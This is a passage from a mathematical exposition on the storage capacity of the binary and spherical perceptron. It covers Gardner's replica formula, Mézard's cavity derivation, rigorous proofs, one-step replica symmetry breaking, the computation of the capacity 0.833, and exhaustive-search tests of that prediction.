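$$q=\mathbb E\big[\tanh^2(\sqrt\psi\,z)\big].$$

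For the derivative with respect to $q$, let $u(q,x)$ be the probability that $x+\sqrt{1-q}\,\xi$ reaches $\kappa$, where $\xi$ is standard normal. The energetic average is then $\mathbb E\ln u(q,\sqrt q\,z)$. Raising $q$ moves variance from $\xi$ to $z$, and $u$ obeys the heat equation $\partial_q u=-\tfrac12\partial_x^2u$. The second derivatives of $u$ cancel, and the rate of change of the average is $-\tfrac12\mathbb E[(\partial_x\ln u)^2]$. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, the second equation is

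$$\psi=\frac{\alpha}{1-q}\;\mathbb E\!\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(X)}{\Psi(X)}\right)^{\!2}\right],\qquad X=\frac{\kappa-\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

Malatesta notes that simple repeated substitution solves the pair of equations numerically. For $\kappa=0$ and loads in an interval around 0.833, Ding and Sun proved that exactly one solution for $q$ lies within an explicit range.

It is easier to compute a single point by choosing $q$, solving the first equation for $\psi$, and then using the second to find the load $\alpha$. For $q=\tfrac12$ and $\kappa=0$, the first equation gives $\psi\approx1.79$. The average in the second is about 1.191, so $\alpha\approx0.75$ and $\mathcal G\approx0.086$. With 1,000 weights and 750 patterns, the formula predicts about $10^{37}$ solutions in a typical problem, while the average number is $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$.

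At small loads the two equations give $q\approx\psi\approx2\alpha/\pi$. This agrees with the common lean found earlier. Each solution has an average product of $\sqrt{2\alpha/\pi}$ with the summed patterns, and if two solutions have nothing else in common, their overlap is the square of this, $2\alpha/\pi$.

### Real weights

For the spherical perceptron, the sum over the cube's corners becomes an average over the sphere of radius $\sqrt N$, and $Z$ becomes the fraction of the sphere that satisfies every pattern. The patterns enter only through the scaled sums, so the energetic term does not change. For the entropic term we need the fraction of lists of $n$ vectors on the sphere whose overlaps all equal $q$. That fraction behaves like $(\det Q)^{N/2}$, where $Q$ is the overlap matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $q$ elsewhere. For two vectors it is $(1-q^2)^{N/2}$. The determinant of $Q$ is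 $(1-q)^{n-1}(1-q+nq)$, so

$$\frac{1}{2n}\ln\det Q=\frac12\ln(1-q)+\frac1{2n}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{nq}{1-q}\right)\;\to\;\frac12\ln(1-q)+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}$$

as $n$ goes to 0. The typical logarithm of the fraction, per weight, is therefore

$$\mathcal F(\alpha,\kappa)=\min_{0\le q\le1}\left[\frac12\ln(1-q)+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)\right].$$

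No conjugate variable is left, and the one stationarity equation is

$$q=\alpha(1-q)\,\mathbb E\!\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(X)}{\Psi(X)}\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

At $\kappa=0$, an overlap of $\tfrac12$ corresponds to a load of about 0.84, where $\mathcal F\approx-0.686$.

This formula also gives a good estimate for binary weights. Krauth and Mézard reasoned that $2^N$ corners spread over the sphere should stop hitting the solution region when the region's fraction of the sphere falls to about $2^{-N}$. That happens when $\mathcal F=-\ln2$, at a load of about 0.847. For Gaussian patterns, the argument is exact above this load. Applying the same random rotation to every pattern leaves their distribution unchanged, so the region has a uniformly random orientation, and the expected number of corners inside it is $2^N$ times its fraction. Above 0.847 this number is exponentially small, so almost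 no problem has a binary solution. Below 0.847 the expected number doesn't settle whether a solution exists, because the region is not a random set of points. Krauth and Mézard pointed out, for instance, that the patterns place no constraint on the directions orthogonal to all of them.

### The capacity curve

As the load grows, the set of weight vectors on the sphere that store all the patterns shrinks. For $\kappa\ge0$ this set is convex, meaning that it contains the shortest arc between any two of its points. If two weight vectors both give sums of at least $\kappa$, so does their midpoint. The midpoint lies inside the sphere, and rescaling it to the surface multiplies its sums by a factor of at least 1, which keeps them at or above $\kappa$ because $\kappa$ is not negative. A convex set cannot break up into distant pieces as its volume goes to zero. In the formula it shrinks to a point,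 and the overlap $q$ of two typical solutions tends to 1.

In this limit the argument $X=(\kappa-\sqrt q\,z)/\sqrt{1-q}$ goes to plus or minus infinity. If $z>\kappa$, the ratio $\varphi(X)/\Psi(X)$ tends to 0. If $z<\kappa$, it approaches $X$ itself, so $(1-q)\,(\varphi(X)/\Psi(X))^2$ tends to $(\kappa-z)^2$. The stationarity equation becomes $1=\alpha_c\,\mathbb E[(\kappa-z)^2;\,z<\kappa]$, where the semicolon restricts the average to that event. Because $z$ and $-z$ have the same distribution, this is

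$$\frac1{\alpha_c(\kappa)}=\mathbb E\big[(\kappa+z)^2;\ \kappa+z>0\big]=(1+\kappa^2)\,\big(1-\Psi(\kappa)\big)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa).$$

At $\kappa=0$ the average is half of $\mathbb E[z^2]=1$, so $1/\alpha_c=\tfrac12$ and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's count. At $\kappa=1$, $1/\alpha_c=2\times0.8413+0.2420=1.9247$, so the capacity is 0.520. The capacity is 0.96 at $\kappa=0.5$ and 0.20 at $\kappa=2$.

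Other restrictions on real weights also change only the entropic term. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) requires the weights to follow a prescribed distribution with mean square 1. The capacity is then $\alpha_c(\kappa)\,(\mathbb E[z\,w(z)])^2$, where $w(z)$ is the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable into one with the prescribed distribution. If half the weights are +1 and half are −1, $w(z)$ is the sign of $z$ and the factor is $(\mathbb E|z|)^2=2/\pi$. At zero margin this gives $4/\pi$, which exceeds the upper bound of 1 on the binary capacity. The formula comes from letting $q$ go to 1, which is the wrong criterion for weights that cannot move continuously, so the binary capacity comes from the zero of $\mathcal G$ instead.

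### Mézard's derivation without replicas

Mézard wrote his 1989 paper as a tribute to Gardner, soon after her death. It recovers the same equations with the *cavity method*, which compares a large system with one that has one extra pattern or weight. The method uses no copies and no limit $n\to0$, so its assumptions are easier to see. Mézard penalized violated patterns instead of forbidding them. With no violations and binary weights, the argument runs as follows.

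Let $m_i$ be the average of weight $i$ over all solutions. For a new pattern with entries $g_i$, the scaled sum varies across solutions with mean $h=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i m_ig_i$. If the weights are weakly correlated across solutions, the sum is Gaussian with variance $1-q$, where $q=\frac1N\sum_im_i^2$. The new pattern rules out the solutions whose sum is below $\kappa$. Across new patterns, $h$ is Gaussian with variance $q$, which reproduces the energetic term.

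Now add a weight $w_0$. It shifts each pattern's sum by $\pm1/\sqrt N$, so it matters only to solutions in which some sum lies within about $1/\sqrt N$ of $\kappa$. Let $p_\mu$ be the density, at $\kappa$, of pattern $\mu$'s sum over the solutions. If different patterns' sums are also weakly correlated, the factors for the patterns multiply, and the number of solutions with a given $w_0$ is proportional to $e^{Hw_0}$, where

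$$H=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{\mu}g_0^\mu\,p_\mu .$$

The average of $w_0$ is therefore $\tanh H$. Since the entries $g_0^\mu$ are independent of the old system, $H$ is Gaussian, with variance $\alpha$ times the average of $p_\mu^2$. Here $p_\mu$ is the density at $\kappa$ of a Gaussian with mean $h$ and variance $1-q$, cut off below $\kappa$, which is $\varphi(X)/(\sqrt{1-q}\,\Psi(X))$ with $X=(\kappa-h)/\sqrt{1-q}$. The variance of $H$ is therefore the $\psi$ of the second stationarity equation. The new weight must be typical of the old ones, so $q=\mathbb E\tanh^2(\sqrt\psi z)$, which is the first stationarity equation.

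So $\psi$ measures how strongly the patterns push on an individual weight. Replica symmetry amounts to two hypotheses about the solutions, that the weights are weakly correlated with one another and that the patterns' sums are too. Mézard expected these hypotheses to fail somewhere for binary weights, whose capacity was still unknown when he wrote. He also derived the TAP equations, a version of the equations for one given set of patterns, which later proofs use.

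### Proofs for real weights

For real weights and $\kappa\ge0$, convexity allows a proof of the weak correlations that Mézard had to assume. Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, gave a complete proof of Gardner's formula for ±1 patterns. They first considered any strictly convex energy function on a convex region. They sliced the region with parallel hyperplanes and applied the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, which implies that the logarithm of the slice volume is a concave function of the slice's position. The distribution of the weight vector's component in any fixed direction therefore has a single peak, with fluctuations that do not grow with $N$. It follows that the average squared correlation between two weights is at most a constant divided by $N$, which is Mézard's first hypothesis.

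Next they replaced each step function $\Theta(u-\kappa)$ with the smooth function $\Psi((\kappa-u)/\sqrt\varepsilon)$. This function is never zero, so its logarithm is finite. The logarithm is also concave. The first result therefore applies, and a rigorous version of the cavity argument gives the self-consistent equation for the smoothed problem.

The last step, letting $\varepsilon$ go to 0, was the hardest. The upper bound on the volume is simple, but the lower bound is difficult because the smoothed problem allows weight vectors that the original one forbids. To handle empty solution regions, which occur for example when two patterns are exactly opposite, they replaced $\ln Z$ with $\ln\max(Z,e^{-KN})$ for a large constant $K$. Below $\alpha_c(\kappa)$, the average of this quantity divided by $N$ converges to $\mathcal F(\alpha,\kappa)$. Above $\alpha_c(\kappa)$, it goes to minus infinity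 as $N$ and then $K$ grow.

Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, found a much shorter proof of the capacity alone, which does not calculate the volume. Put the patterns in the rows of an $M\times N$ matrix $A$ of independent standard normal entries, and let $x$ be a weight vector of length 1. Some $x$ satisfies every pattern exactly when

$$\min_{\|x\|=1}\ \max_{\|\lambda\|=1,\,\lambda\ge0}\ \sum_{\mu}\lambda_\mu\big(\kappa-(Ax)_\mu\big)\le0,$$

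because the maximum over $\lambda$ is positive whenever some pattern falls short of $\kappa$. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, due to Gordon, bounds this quantity from below by one in which two random vectors, $a$ with $M$ entries and $b$ with $N$, replace the matrix. The simpler problem has an explicit solution. Its value is the length of the vector with entries $\max(a_\mu+\kappa,0)$, minus the length of $b$, which is close to

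$$\sqrt{N}\left(\sqrt{\alpha\,\mathbb E[(\kappa+z)^2;\kappa+z>0]}-1\right).$$

When this quantity is positive, no solution exists. Its sign changes exactly at Gardner's capacity, and this half of the proof works for every $\kappa$, positive or negative.

The other half, which shows that solutions exist below the capacity, needs an inequality in the opposite direction. Stojnic got it by exchanging the minimum and the maximum and applying the comparison again. The exchange is valid only if both variables range over convex sets, and the sphere is not convex. For positive $\kappa$ he could replace it with the solid ball, since any solution inside the ball can be scaled up to the surface. For negative $\kappa$ the replacement fails, because the zero vector lies in the ball and satisfies every constraint. Gardner's formula remains only an upper bound there. Talagrand had conjectured this bound,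 and Stojnic's argument proved it. With a negative margin each pattern removes a cap from the sphere, and Malatesta notes that the remaining region is not convex and can be disconnected.

The binary problem is not convex at any margin, because the midpoint of two different corners of the cube is never a corner. The half of Stojnic's proof that rules out solutions still applies, since it places no condition on the set of allowed weight vectors. *Discrete perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2013) takes the minimum over the corners of a cube inscribed in the unit sphere. The largest inner product of a corner with the random vector $b$ is only about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times the length of $b$, whereas a point on the sphere can attain the full length. Solutions therefore cannot exist above $\frac2\pi\alpha_c(\kappa)$. At zero margin this is $4/\pi$ again, now proved as an upper bound, but it is weaker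 than the bound of 1 from counting. At $\kappa=1$ it is 0.331, which improves on the counting bound of 0.377.

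## Reading the capacity off the replica formula

The replica formula gives a typical entropy $\mathcal G$ for every load, but finding the capacity also requires a criterion for the load at which solutions run out. For real weights, this happens when the overlap $q$ of two typical solutions reaches 1. Krauth and Mézard recall that Gardner and Derrida's *Optimal storage properties of neural network models* (1988) applied this criterion to binary weights and obtained $4/\pi\approx1.27$, which is above the counting bound of 1. Krauth and Mézard instead used the load at which the entropy reaches zero and obtained 0.83.

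### Where 4/π comes from

Write the two stationarity equations as $q=P(\psi)$ and $\psi=R(q,\alpha)$, where $P$ and $R$ stand for their right-hand sides and $X=(\kappa-\sqrt q\,z)/\sqrt{1-q}$ as before. Multiplying the second equation by $(1-q)^2$ gives

$$\psi(1-q)^2=\alpha\,B(q),\qquad B(q)=(1-q)\,\mathbb E\!\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(X)}{\Psi(X)}\right)^2\right].$$

As $q$ goes to 1, $\psi$ must go to infinity. At zero margin, $B(q)$ tends to ½, by the same limit that gave the capacity of 2 for real weights. On the left side, $1-q$ equals $\mathbb E[\operatorname{sech}^2(\sqrt\psi z)]$. For large $\psi$ this average comes almost entirely from $z$ near 0, where the normal density is close to $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Since $\operatorname{sech}^2$ has total area 2, $1-q$ is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi\psi)}$, and the left side tends to $2/\pi$. The load therefore tends to $(2/\pi)/(1/2)=4/\pi$.

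Krauth and Mézard picked out four special loads at zero margin. Solving the equations at each of them gives these values:

| Load | Overlap q | Entropy from the formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0.56 | 0 | The entropy reaches zero |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.20 | The counting bound rules out solutions above this load |
| 1.015 | 0.72 | −0.23 | Replica symmetry becomes locally unstable |
| 1.273 | 1 | −∞ | The overlap reaches 1 |

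Between the first load and the last, the formula contradicts itself by predicting both that some weight vector satisfies every pattern and that the number of such vectors is exponentially smaller than 1. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 patterns, the predicted typical count is about $10^{-89}$.

### Why the entropy has to stop at zero

For real weights, the logarithm measures the volume of the solution region, which can be as small as we like without the region being empty. So it makes sense for the logarithm to fall to minus infinity as $q$ tends to 1.

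With binary weights, the entropy is the logarithm of a whole number of solutions, so it cannot be negative if any solution exists. The last solutions are not close together. At load 0.833, the formula gives an overlap of 0.56, so two typical solutions still differ on 22% of their weights. One more batch of patterns can eliminate all the remaining solutions before they converge to a single configuration.

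Krauth and Mézard's estimate of 0.847 from the spherical perceptron also suggests a modest overlap, since two typical real-valued solutions at that load overlap by only about 0.5.

The replica-symmetric formula is wrong above 0.833 because it gives a negative entropy there, but solutions could still exist. A correct formula with a different pattern of overlaps might give a positive entropy at a load of 0.9, for example. Krauth and Mézard therefore looked for a consistent replica solution above 0.833.

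### One step of replica symmetry breaking

They kept Gardner and Derrida's penalty factor $e^{-\beta}$ for each violated pattern, which amounts to working at a positive temperature $T=1/\beta$. Let $g(\beta)$ be the typical value of $\frac1N\ln Z$ under replica symmetry. It splits into

$$g(\beta)=s(\beta)-\beta e(\beta),$$

where $e$ is the number of violated patterns per weight among the vectors that dominate $Z$, and $s$ is the entropy of those vectors. Differentiating gives $g'(\beta)=-e(\beta)$. Lowering the temperature puts more weight on vectors with few violations, and the storage problem is the limit $T\to0$.

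The simplest way to break replica symmetry, due to Giorgio Parisi, divides the $n$ copies into groups of $m$. Two copies in the same group have overlap $q_1$, and copies in different groups have a smaller overlap $q_0$. The weight vectors that dominate $Z$ then form clusters, with overlap $q_1$ inside a cluster and $q_0$ between clusters. As $n$ goes to 0, $m$ becomes a number between 0 and 1, and $1-m$ is the average probability that two independently chosen copies fall in the same cluster.

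Together with the conjugate variables of $q_0$ and $q_1$, this makes five parameters and five stationarity equations. Krauth and Mézard solved these numerically and found only the replica-symmetric solution for $q_1$ below 1. They then set $q_1=1$, which makes all copies in a group identical.

The formula now simplifies. If the shared weight vector of a group violates $k$ patterns, the group contributes $(e^{-\beta k})^m=e^{-\beta m k}$. Each group therefore acts as a single copy at inverse temperature $\beta m$. There are $n/m$ groups, so the typical value of $\frac1N\ln Z$ becomes

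$$\frac{g(\beta m)}{m}.$$

The remaining parameter $m$ must make this stationary. With $b=\beta m$, the expression equals $\beta\,g(b)/b$, and

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\frac{g(b)}{b}=-\frac{g(b)+b\,e(b)}{b^2}=-\frac{s(b)}{b^2}.$$

The derivative is zero exactly where the replica-symmetric entropy is zero, at a temperature we call $T_c$. This gives $m=T/T_c$, and because $m$ cannot exceed 1, the new solution applies only below $T_c$.

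Above load 0.833, the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero at a positive temperature $T_c$, where the system freezes. Substituting $s=0$ into the formula gives $\frac1N\ln Z=-\beta\,e(1/T_c)$ at every lower temperature, so the entropy stays at zero and the number of violated patterns stops falling. That number is positive because every pattern has some chance of being violated at a positive temperature, so even the best weight vectors violate a fixed fraction of the patterns. Below load 0.833, the entropy is still positive at zero temperature, so the system does not freeze and the replica-symmetric formula remains valid. The capacity is therefore the load at which $\mathcal G$ vanishes.

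The same freezing occurs in the *random energy model*, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980. Each of its $2^N$ configurations has an independent Gaussian energy. With a suitable energy scale, the entropy per unit is $\ln2-1/(4T^2)$, which reaches zero at $T\approx0.60$. Below that temperature the system stays in the few configurations of lowest energy, so further cooling changes nothing. Krauth and Mézard found identical behaviour in the perceptron's frozen phase. Above its freezing temperature, the random energy model agrees with the simple average of $Z$ because its energies are independent, but the perceptron doesn't, because two weight vectors that share many weights tend to violate the same patterns.

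Freezing does not change the entropy formula below the capacity. Aubin and colleagues list three types of solution to the one-step equations: the replica-symmetric one with $q_0=q_1$, the frozen one with $q_1=1$, and ordinary clusters with $q_1$ in between. The first two have the same free energy, so they give the same number of satisfying weight vectors. They differ in how far apart those vectors lie, which matters for algorithms that search for them.

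### Why the stability test gave no warning

The standard check on a replica-symmetric solution is the de Almeida–Thouless test. It asks whether the solution survives small differences between the overlaps of different pairs of copies. With $h(x)=\varphi(x)/\Psi(x)$ and $h'$ its derivative, the binary perceptron passes the test as long as

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-q)^2}\;\mathbb E\big[h'(X)^2\big]\;\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{sech}^4(\sqrt\psi\,z)\big]<1.$$

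The replica-symmetric solution stops being correct at load 0.833, but the left side of the stability condition is only about 0.54 there, well below the value of 1 at which the solution becomes unstable. It reaches 1 at load 1.015. Gardner and Derrida had already noticed that the instability occurs below $4/\pi$, so they knew replica symmetry had to break. But 1.015 can't be the capacity either, because it is above the counting bound.

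The test detects only small departures from equal overlaps. In the frozen solution, the overlap within a group is 1 while the overlap between groups is near 0.56, so no gradual change leads to it from the equal-overlap solution. Supercooled water is similarly stable against small disturbances even though ice has lower free energy.

Krauth and Mézard saw this in their numerical work. If $m$ is held fixed and its equation ignored, two broken solutions exist above load 1.015. One splits off smoothly from the replica-symmetric solution at that load. The other has more widely separated overlaps and also exists below 1.015, where the replica-symmetric solution passes the stability test.

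The instability at 1.015 does not matter. Obuchi and Kabashima (2009), in *Weight space structure and analysis using a finite replica number*, solved the problem for every positive $n$ rather than only in the limit $n\to0$. They found that the frozen solution has already replaced the replica-symmetric solution at every combination of $n$ and load where the latter is locally unstable.

Their calculation also gives the probability that a problem above the capacity can still be solved, which falls exponentially with $N$. From load 1.245 upward, this probability behaves like $2^{N-M}$, so the counting bound is exact to leading exponential order. The transition at 1.245 is different from the one at the nearby load $4/\pi\approx1.273$.

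### Checking a second step

A consistent solution at one step of symmetry breaking could still be an approximation. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, for example, the exact answer requires infinitely many steps. Krauth and Mézard therefore tried a second step, with three overlaps $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ and two group sizes. When $q_2=1$, the innermost groups again collapse to single copies, and the formula reduces to the one-step expression at a higher temperature. They had already optimised that expression and found only solutions with $q_1=q_0$ or $q_1=1$, neither of which adds a new level of clusters.

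This evidence was good but not conclusive, even by the standards of the replica method. It relied on difficult numerical solutions of the one-step equations, mostly at zero margin and for loads between 0.833 and 1.015. They did not examine further steps, and they wrote that their solution "might be exact". The proof that Shmalo completed in 2026 confirms, without assuming anything about replicas, that the capacity is the zero of $\mathcal G$.

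### Computing the number

The calculation needs only one-dimensional averages over a normal variable:

1. Choose a load $\alpha$ and start from $q=0$.
2. Replace $q$ with $P(R(q,\alpha))$ and repeat until it stops changing. Then set $\psi=R(q,\alpha)$.
3. Evaluate $\mathcal G(\alpha,q,\psi)$.
4. If the result is positive, try a higher load. If it is negative, try a lower one. Halve the interval until it is short enough.

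Bisection can safely start from the interval 0.5 to 1. At load 0.5 the entropy should be 0.314, the value Obuchi and Kabashima report, which makes a convenient test of the code. At load 1 it should be about −0.20. Twenty halvings of the interval then fix the capacity to within about $5\times10^{-7}$.

Ding and Sun proved that the fixed point is unique near the capacity by showing that the map $q\mapsto P(R(q,\alpha))$ has slope below 1 on the relevant range of $q$, which also guarantees that the iteration converges. They proved that the entropy at the fixed point decreases strictly with the load and has exactly one zero in their interval of loads.

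At the capacity the slope is about 0.74, so each pass removes roughly a quarter of the remaining error, and gaining one decimal digit of accuracy takes about eight passes. Starting from $q=0.5$ at load 0.8330786, the first pass gives 0.519, and the iteration converges to 0.564.

The earlier shortcut for computing a single point avoids the iteration here too. Vary $\psi$, with $q=P(\psi)$ and $\alpha=\psi(1-q)^2/B(q)$, until $\mathcal G$ is zero.

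Both averages in $\mathcal G$ at the capacity can be computed by adding up the function being averaged at the 21 points $z=-5,-4.5,\dots,5$, with each value multiplied by $0.5\,\varphi(z)$. This gives at least four correct decimals. A program should compute the tail probability $\Psi(X)$ with the complementary error function, as $\tfrac12\operatorname{erfc}(X/\sqrt2)$. In double precision, subtracting the cumulative probability from 1 gives exactly zero once $X$ exceeds about 8.3, and the logarithm then fails.

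### The solution at the capacity

The recipe converges to $\alpha^*=0.8330786$, $q=0.56395$ and $\psi=2.57635$. We can check these values by hand. With $1-q=0.43605$, the average of $(\varphi(X)/\Psi(X))^2$ is 1.3485, and

$$R(q,\alpha^*)=\frac{0.83308}{0.43605}\times1.3485\approx2.576,$$

which is $\psi$ again. The three terms of $\mathcal G$ are:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $-\psi(1-q)/2$ | $-2.57635\times0.43605/2$ | −0.5617 |
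| $\mathbb E\ln(2\cosh\sqrt\psi z)$ | average over $z$ | +1.4671 |
| $\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi(X)$ | $0.8330786\times(-1.0868)$ | −0.9054 |

At the capacity, the terms of the replica formula add up to zero. Each new weight there typically multiplies the number of solutions by $e^{0.9054}\approx2.47$, and each new pattern divides it by $e^{1.0868}\approx2.96$. The capacity is the ratio of the two logarithms, $0.9054/1.0868=0.833$.

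Near the capacity, $\mathcal G$ falls at a rate of 1.087 per unit of load, so an error of 0.0001 in the entropy shifts the capacity by slightly less than 0.0001.

### Only one solution to find

Ding and Sun's result covers loads close to 0.833, with one step checked numerically. If the equations had several solutions at other loads or margins, the recipe could settle on the wrong one. Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, ruled this out for every margin $\kappa\ge0$ with a proof that uses no computer. The equations have exactly one solution when

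$$\alpha<\frac{2}{\pi\,\mathbb E[(\kappa-Z)^2;\ \kappa-Z>0]},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and no solution from that load on. At zero margin the limit is $4/\pi$. For any margin $\kappa\ge0$ it equals $2/\pi$ times the capacity for real weights, which is also the upper bound that Stojnic proved for the binary capacity.

The proof uses the equation $\psi(1-q)^2=\alpha B(q)$, with $q=P(\psi)$ on both sides. The left side can be written as

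$$\frac1{2\pi}\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\operatorname{sech}^2(y)\,e^{-y^2/(2\psi)}\,dy\right)^2,$$

which increases with $\psi$ from 0 towards $2/\pi$. If $B$ decreases as $q$ grows, the right side decreases, and the two sides can meet only once. They do meet if $2/\pi$ is larger than the limit of the right side, which gives the condition on $\alpha$.

Proving that $B$ decreases is the hard step. Nakajima wrote the derivative of $B$ as the average of an explicit function of $X$. This function is at most $-4(\pi-3)/\pi^2\approx-0.0574$ when $X$ is positive or zero, and at most $1/18\approx0.0556$ when $X$ is negative. For a margin of zero or more, $X$ is negative with probability at most ½, so the average is always negative. The two bounds are so close in size that the proof needs a good lower bound on $\pi$, and Archimedes' bound of 223/71 is enough.

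Because the fixed point is unique, the recipe also converges to it at any load below the limit. Both $P$ and $R$ increase with $q$, so iterates that start from $q=0$ rise and cannot pass the fixed point. Nakajima proved that as the load approaches the limit, $q$ tends to 1 and the entropy to minus infinity. The entropy is $\ln2$ with no patterns and falls with every added pattern, so it crosses zero exactly once, before $q$ reaches 1.

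## Checking the prediction by exhaustive search

For small N, a computer can try every weight vector and find exactly how many patterns a binary perceptron stores. This search uses none of the replica method's assumptions, so it was the main independent test of the predicted capacity of 0.833 before anyone had a proof. But the prediction applies to infinite N, and exact searches have stopped at about 40 weights.

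### The measurement and its cost

An exhaustive search starts with a list of all $2^N$ weight vectors. It draws random patterns one at a time and, after each one, deletes the vectors that misclassify it. $M_N$ is the number of patterns drawn before the one that empties the list. The procedure repeats this for many random instances, averages $M_N/N$, and extrapolates the averages to large $N$.

Some experimenters record the last load at which a solution exists, and others record the first at which none does. The two values differ by 1/N, which vanishes as N goes to infinity but is 0.04 at N = 25.

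The search doesn't need to store the list of surviving weight vectors. It can draw 2N patterns in advance and count how many each weight vector satisfies before its first failure. The largest count over all vectors is $M_N$. By the counting bound, some weight vector satisfies all 2N patterns with probability at most $2^{-N}$, so the search almost never needs more patterns.

Calculating one weighted sum from scratch takes N operations. A *Gray code* avoids most of this work by ordering the vectors so that each differs from the previous one in a single weight. For N = 3, flipping weights 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 visits all eight vectors. In general, step k flips the weight whose position is one more than the number of trailing zeros in k's binary form. Flipping weight i changes a pattern's sum by $\pm 2g_i$, so updating each sum takes one addition per step.

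Each extra weight doubles the number of weight vectors to check. With 60 patterns, N = 30 takes about $6\times10^{10}$ additions per instance, and N = 40 takes over a thousand times more.

### One, two and three weights

The smallest cases can be solved by hand. $M_N$ is at least $M$ exactly when the first $M$ patterns can be stored together, so the mean of $M_N$ is the sum over $M \ge 1$ of the probability that this happens.

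With one weight and Gaussian patterns, M patterns are storable if they all have the same sign, which happens with probability $2\cdot2^{-M}$. Summing this over $M \ge 1$ gives a mean capacity of 2.

With two weights, the four weight vectors are the corners of a square. The larger entry of a pattern determines the sign of the sum, so each pattern keeps two adjacent corners. A given corner survives M patterns with probability $2^{-M}$, and a given pair of adjacent corners with probability $4^{-M}$. Opposite corners never survive together. Adding the four corners and subtracting the four adjacent pairs gives

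$$P(M)=4\cdot2^{-M}-4\cdot4^{-M}.$$

With two weights, the probability that some choice of binary weights classifies all M random patterns correctly is 1 for one pattern, 3/4 for two and 7/16 for three. Summing this probability over all M ≥ 1 gives the mean number of patterns that can be stored when they are added one at a time, $4-\tfrac43=\tfrac83$, so the mean capacity is 4/3 per weight.

The same method works for the eight corners of a cube. Each pattern keeps either the four corners of one face, with total probability 0.649, or one corner and its three neighbours, with total probability 0.351. The mean capacity is 1.136.

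The table also gives the results for ±1 patterns, with the two possible rules for a sum of exactly zero.

| Weights | Gaussian patterns, mean capacity | Standard deviation | ±1 patterns, ties count as stored | ±1 patterns, ties count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.41 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 0.82 | 3.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1.136 | 0.59 | 1.143 | 1.143 |

Finite-size effects are large, since all three Gaussian values are above 1, an upper limit for infinite N. Extrapolating is also risky. A straight line in 1/N gives 0.667 at infinite N when fitted to the values for one and two weights, and 0.742 when fitted to those for two and three. A parabola through all three points gives 0.779. These estimates rise toward 0.833, but all are well below it.

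The ±1 columns are erratic because of ties, where the weighted sum is zero. With two weights, the pattern (+1, −1) gives sums of 2, 0, 0 and −2 over the four weight vectors. Each pattern therefore rules out one vector if ties count as stored and three if they count as failures. With an odd number of weights, the sum cannot be zero, and ±1 patterns behave almost exactly like Gaussian ones.

The effect of ties shrinks slowly as N grows. For even N the sum takes only even values, so accepting ties by requiring the sum to be at least 0 is roughly like requiring a continuous sum to be at least −1, a margin of $-1/\sqrt N$. Rejecting ties corresponds to a margin of $+1/\sqrt N$. Near zero margin, the replica formula's capacity falls by about 1.08 per unit of margin, so accepting ties should give a capacity about $1.08/\sqrt N$ above the true value, and rejecting them should give one about $1.08/\sqrt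 N$ below it. That is 0.11 at N = 100 and 0.01 at N = 10,000.

### Early measurements

When Krauth and Mézard published their prediction of 0.83, they compared it with three sets of simulations. Gardner and Derrida had found a capacity of 0.75 ± 0.05 from small systems, which Krauth and Mézard called marginally compatible with their value. Edoardo Amaldi and Stamatis Nicolis had estimated a capacity between 0.6 and 0.9. Krauth and Opper came closest, with about 0.82. They enumerated all weights for networks of up to 25 neurons and used Gaussian patterns to reduce finite-size effects.

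Krauth and Opper also measured the largest margin that can be reached at other loads. At load 10 they found −1.52 ± 0.02, which agrees with the replica prediction of −1.508. This is weak evidence for the replica formula, because the counting bound limits the margin to −1.499 and the measurement error is too large to separate the two values. The capacity at zero margin is a much better test, because the replica formula gives 0.833 and the counting bound gives 1.

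Enumeration can also test replica predictions other than the capacity. Weigt and Engel (1996), in *Multifractality and percolation in the coupling space of perceptrons*, enumerated all $2^N$ weight vectors in Gray-code order for N from 10 to 30. They averaged over 10,000 sets of Gaussian inputs at N = 10 but only 10 sets at N = 30. For each set, they grouped the weight vectors by the labeling they produce and counted the vectors in each group. The replica method predicts how many groups have a given size, and that the typical group shrinks to a single vector at load 0.833.

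The measured histograms had the predicted shape but lay above the predicted curves. Weigt and Engel showed that the excess is a finite-size effect. At low loads nearly all $2^M$ labelings occur and most have groups of similar size, so the histogram is a narrow peak. Its height must exceed the infinite-N value for the total to be correct. On their logarithmic scale, the excess shrinks like $(\log N)/N$. At load 0.5 this correction agreed very well with the enumeration.

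### A misleading extrapolation

In 1997 an exhaustive search appeared to contradict the prediction. Nadler and Fink, in *Finite size scaling in neural networks*, enumerated every weight assignment for systems of up to 30 weights. At each size and load, they tested about 1,000 sets of Gaussian patterns and measured the fraction that could be stored.

Their extrapolation was modelled on real weights, where Cover's curves for all sizes cross at the capacity. Near it they fall onto a single curve when plotted against $(\alpha-2)\sqrt N$. Nadler and Fink assumed that binary weights behave similarly, with the fraction depending only on

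$$y=(\alpha-\alpha^*)\,N^{1/\nu},$$

where the exponent $\nu$ is unknown. They chose $\alpha^*$ and $\nu$ to bring the curves together as closely as possible. The best fit was $\alpha^*=0.796\pm0.010$ and $\nu=1.68\pm0.09$, with a storable fraction of about 0.70 at the capacity.

The predicted 0.833 is almost four error bars above this estimate. Nadler and Fink suggested that if their scaling assumption held, one step of replica symmetry breaking might not be enough. However, their error bar came from resampling the data, so it measured the noise but not whether 30 weights are enough for the scaling to hold.

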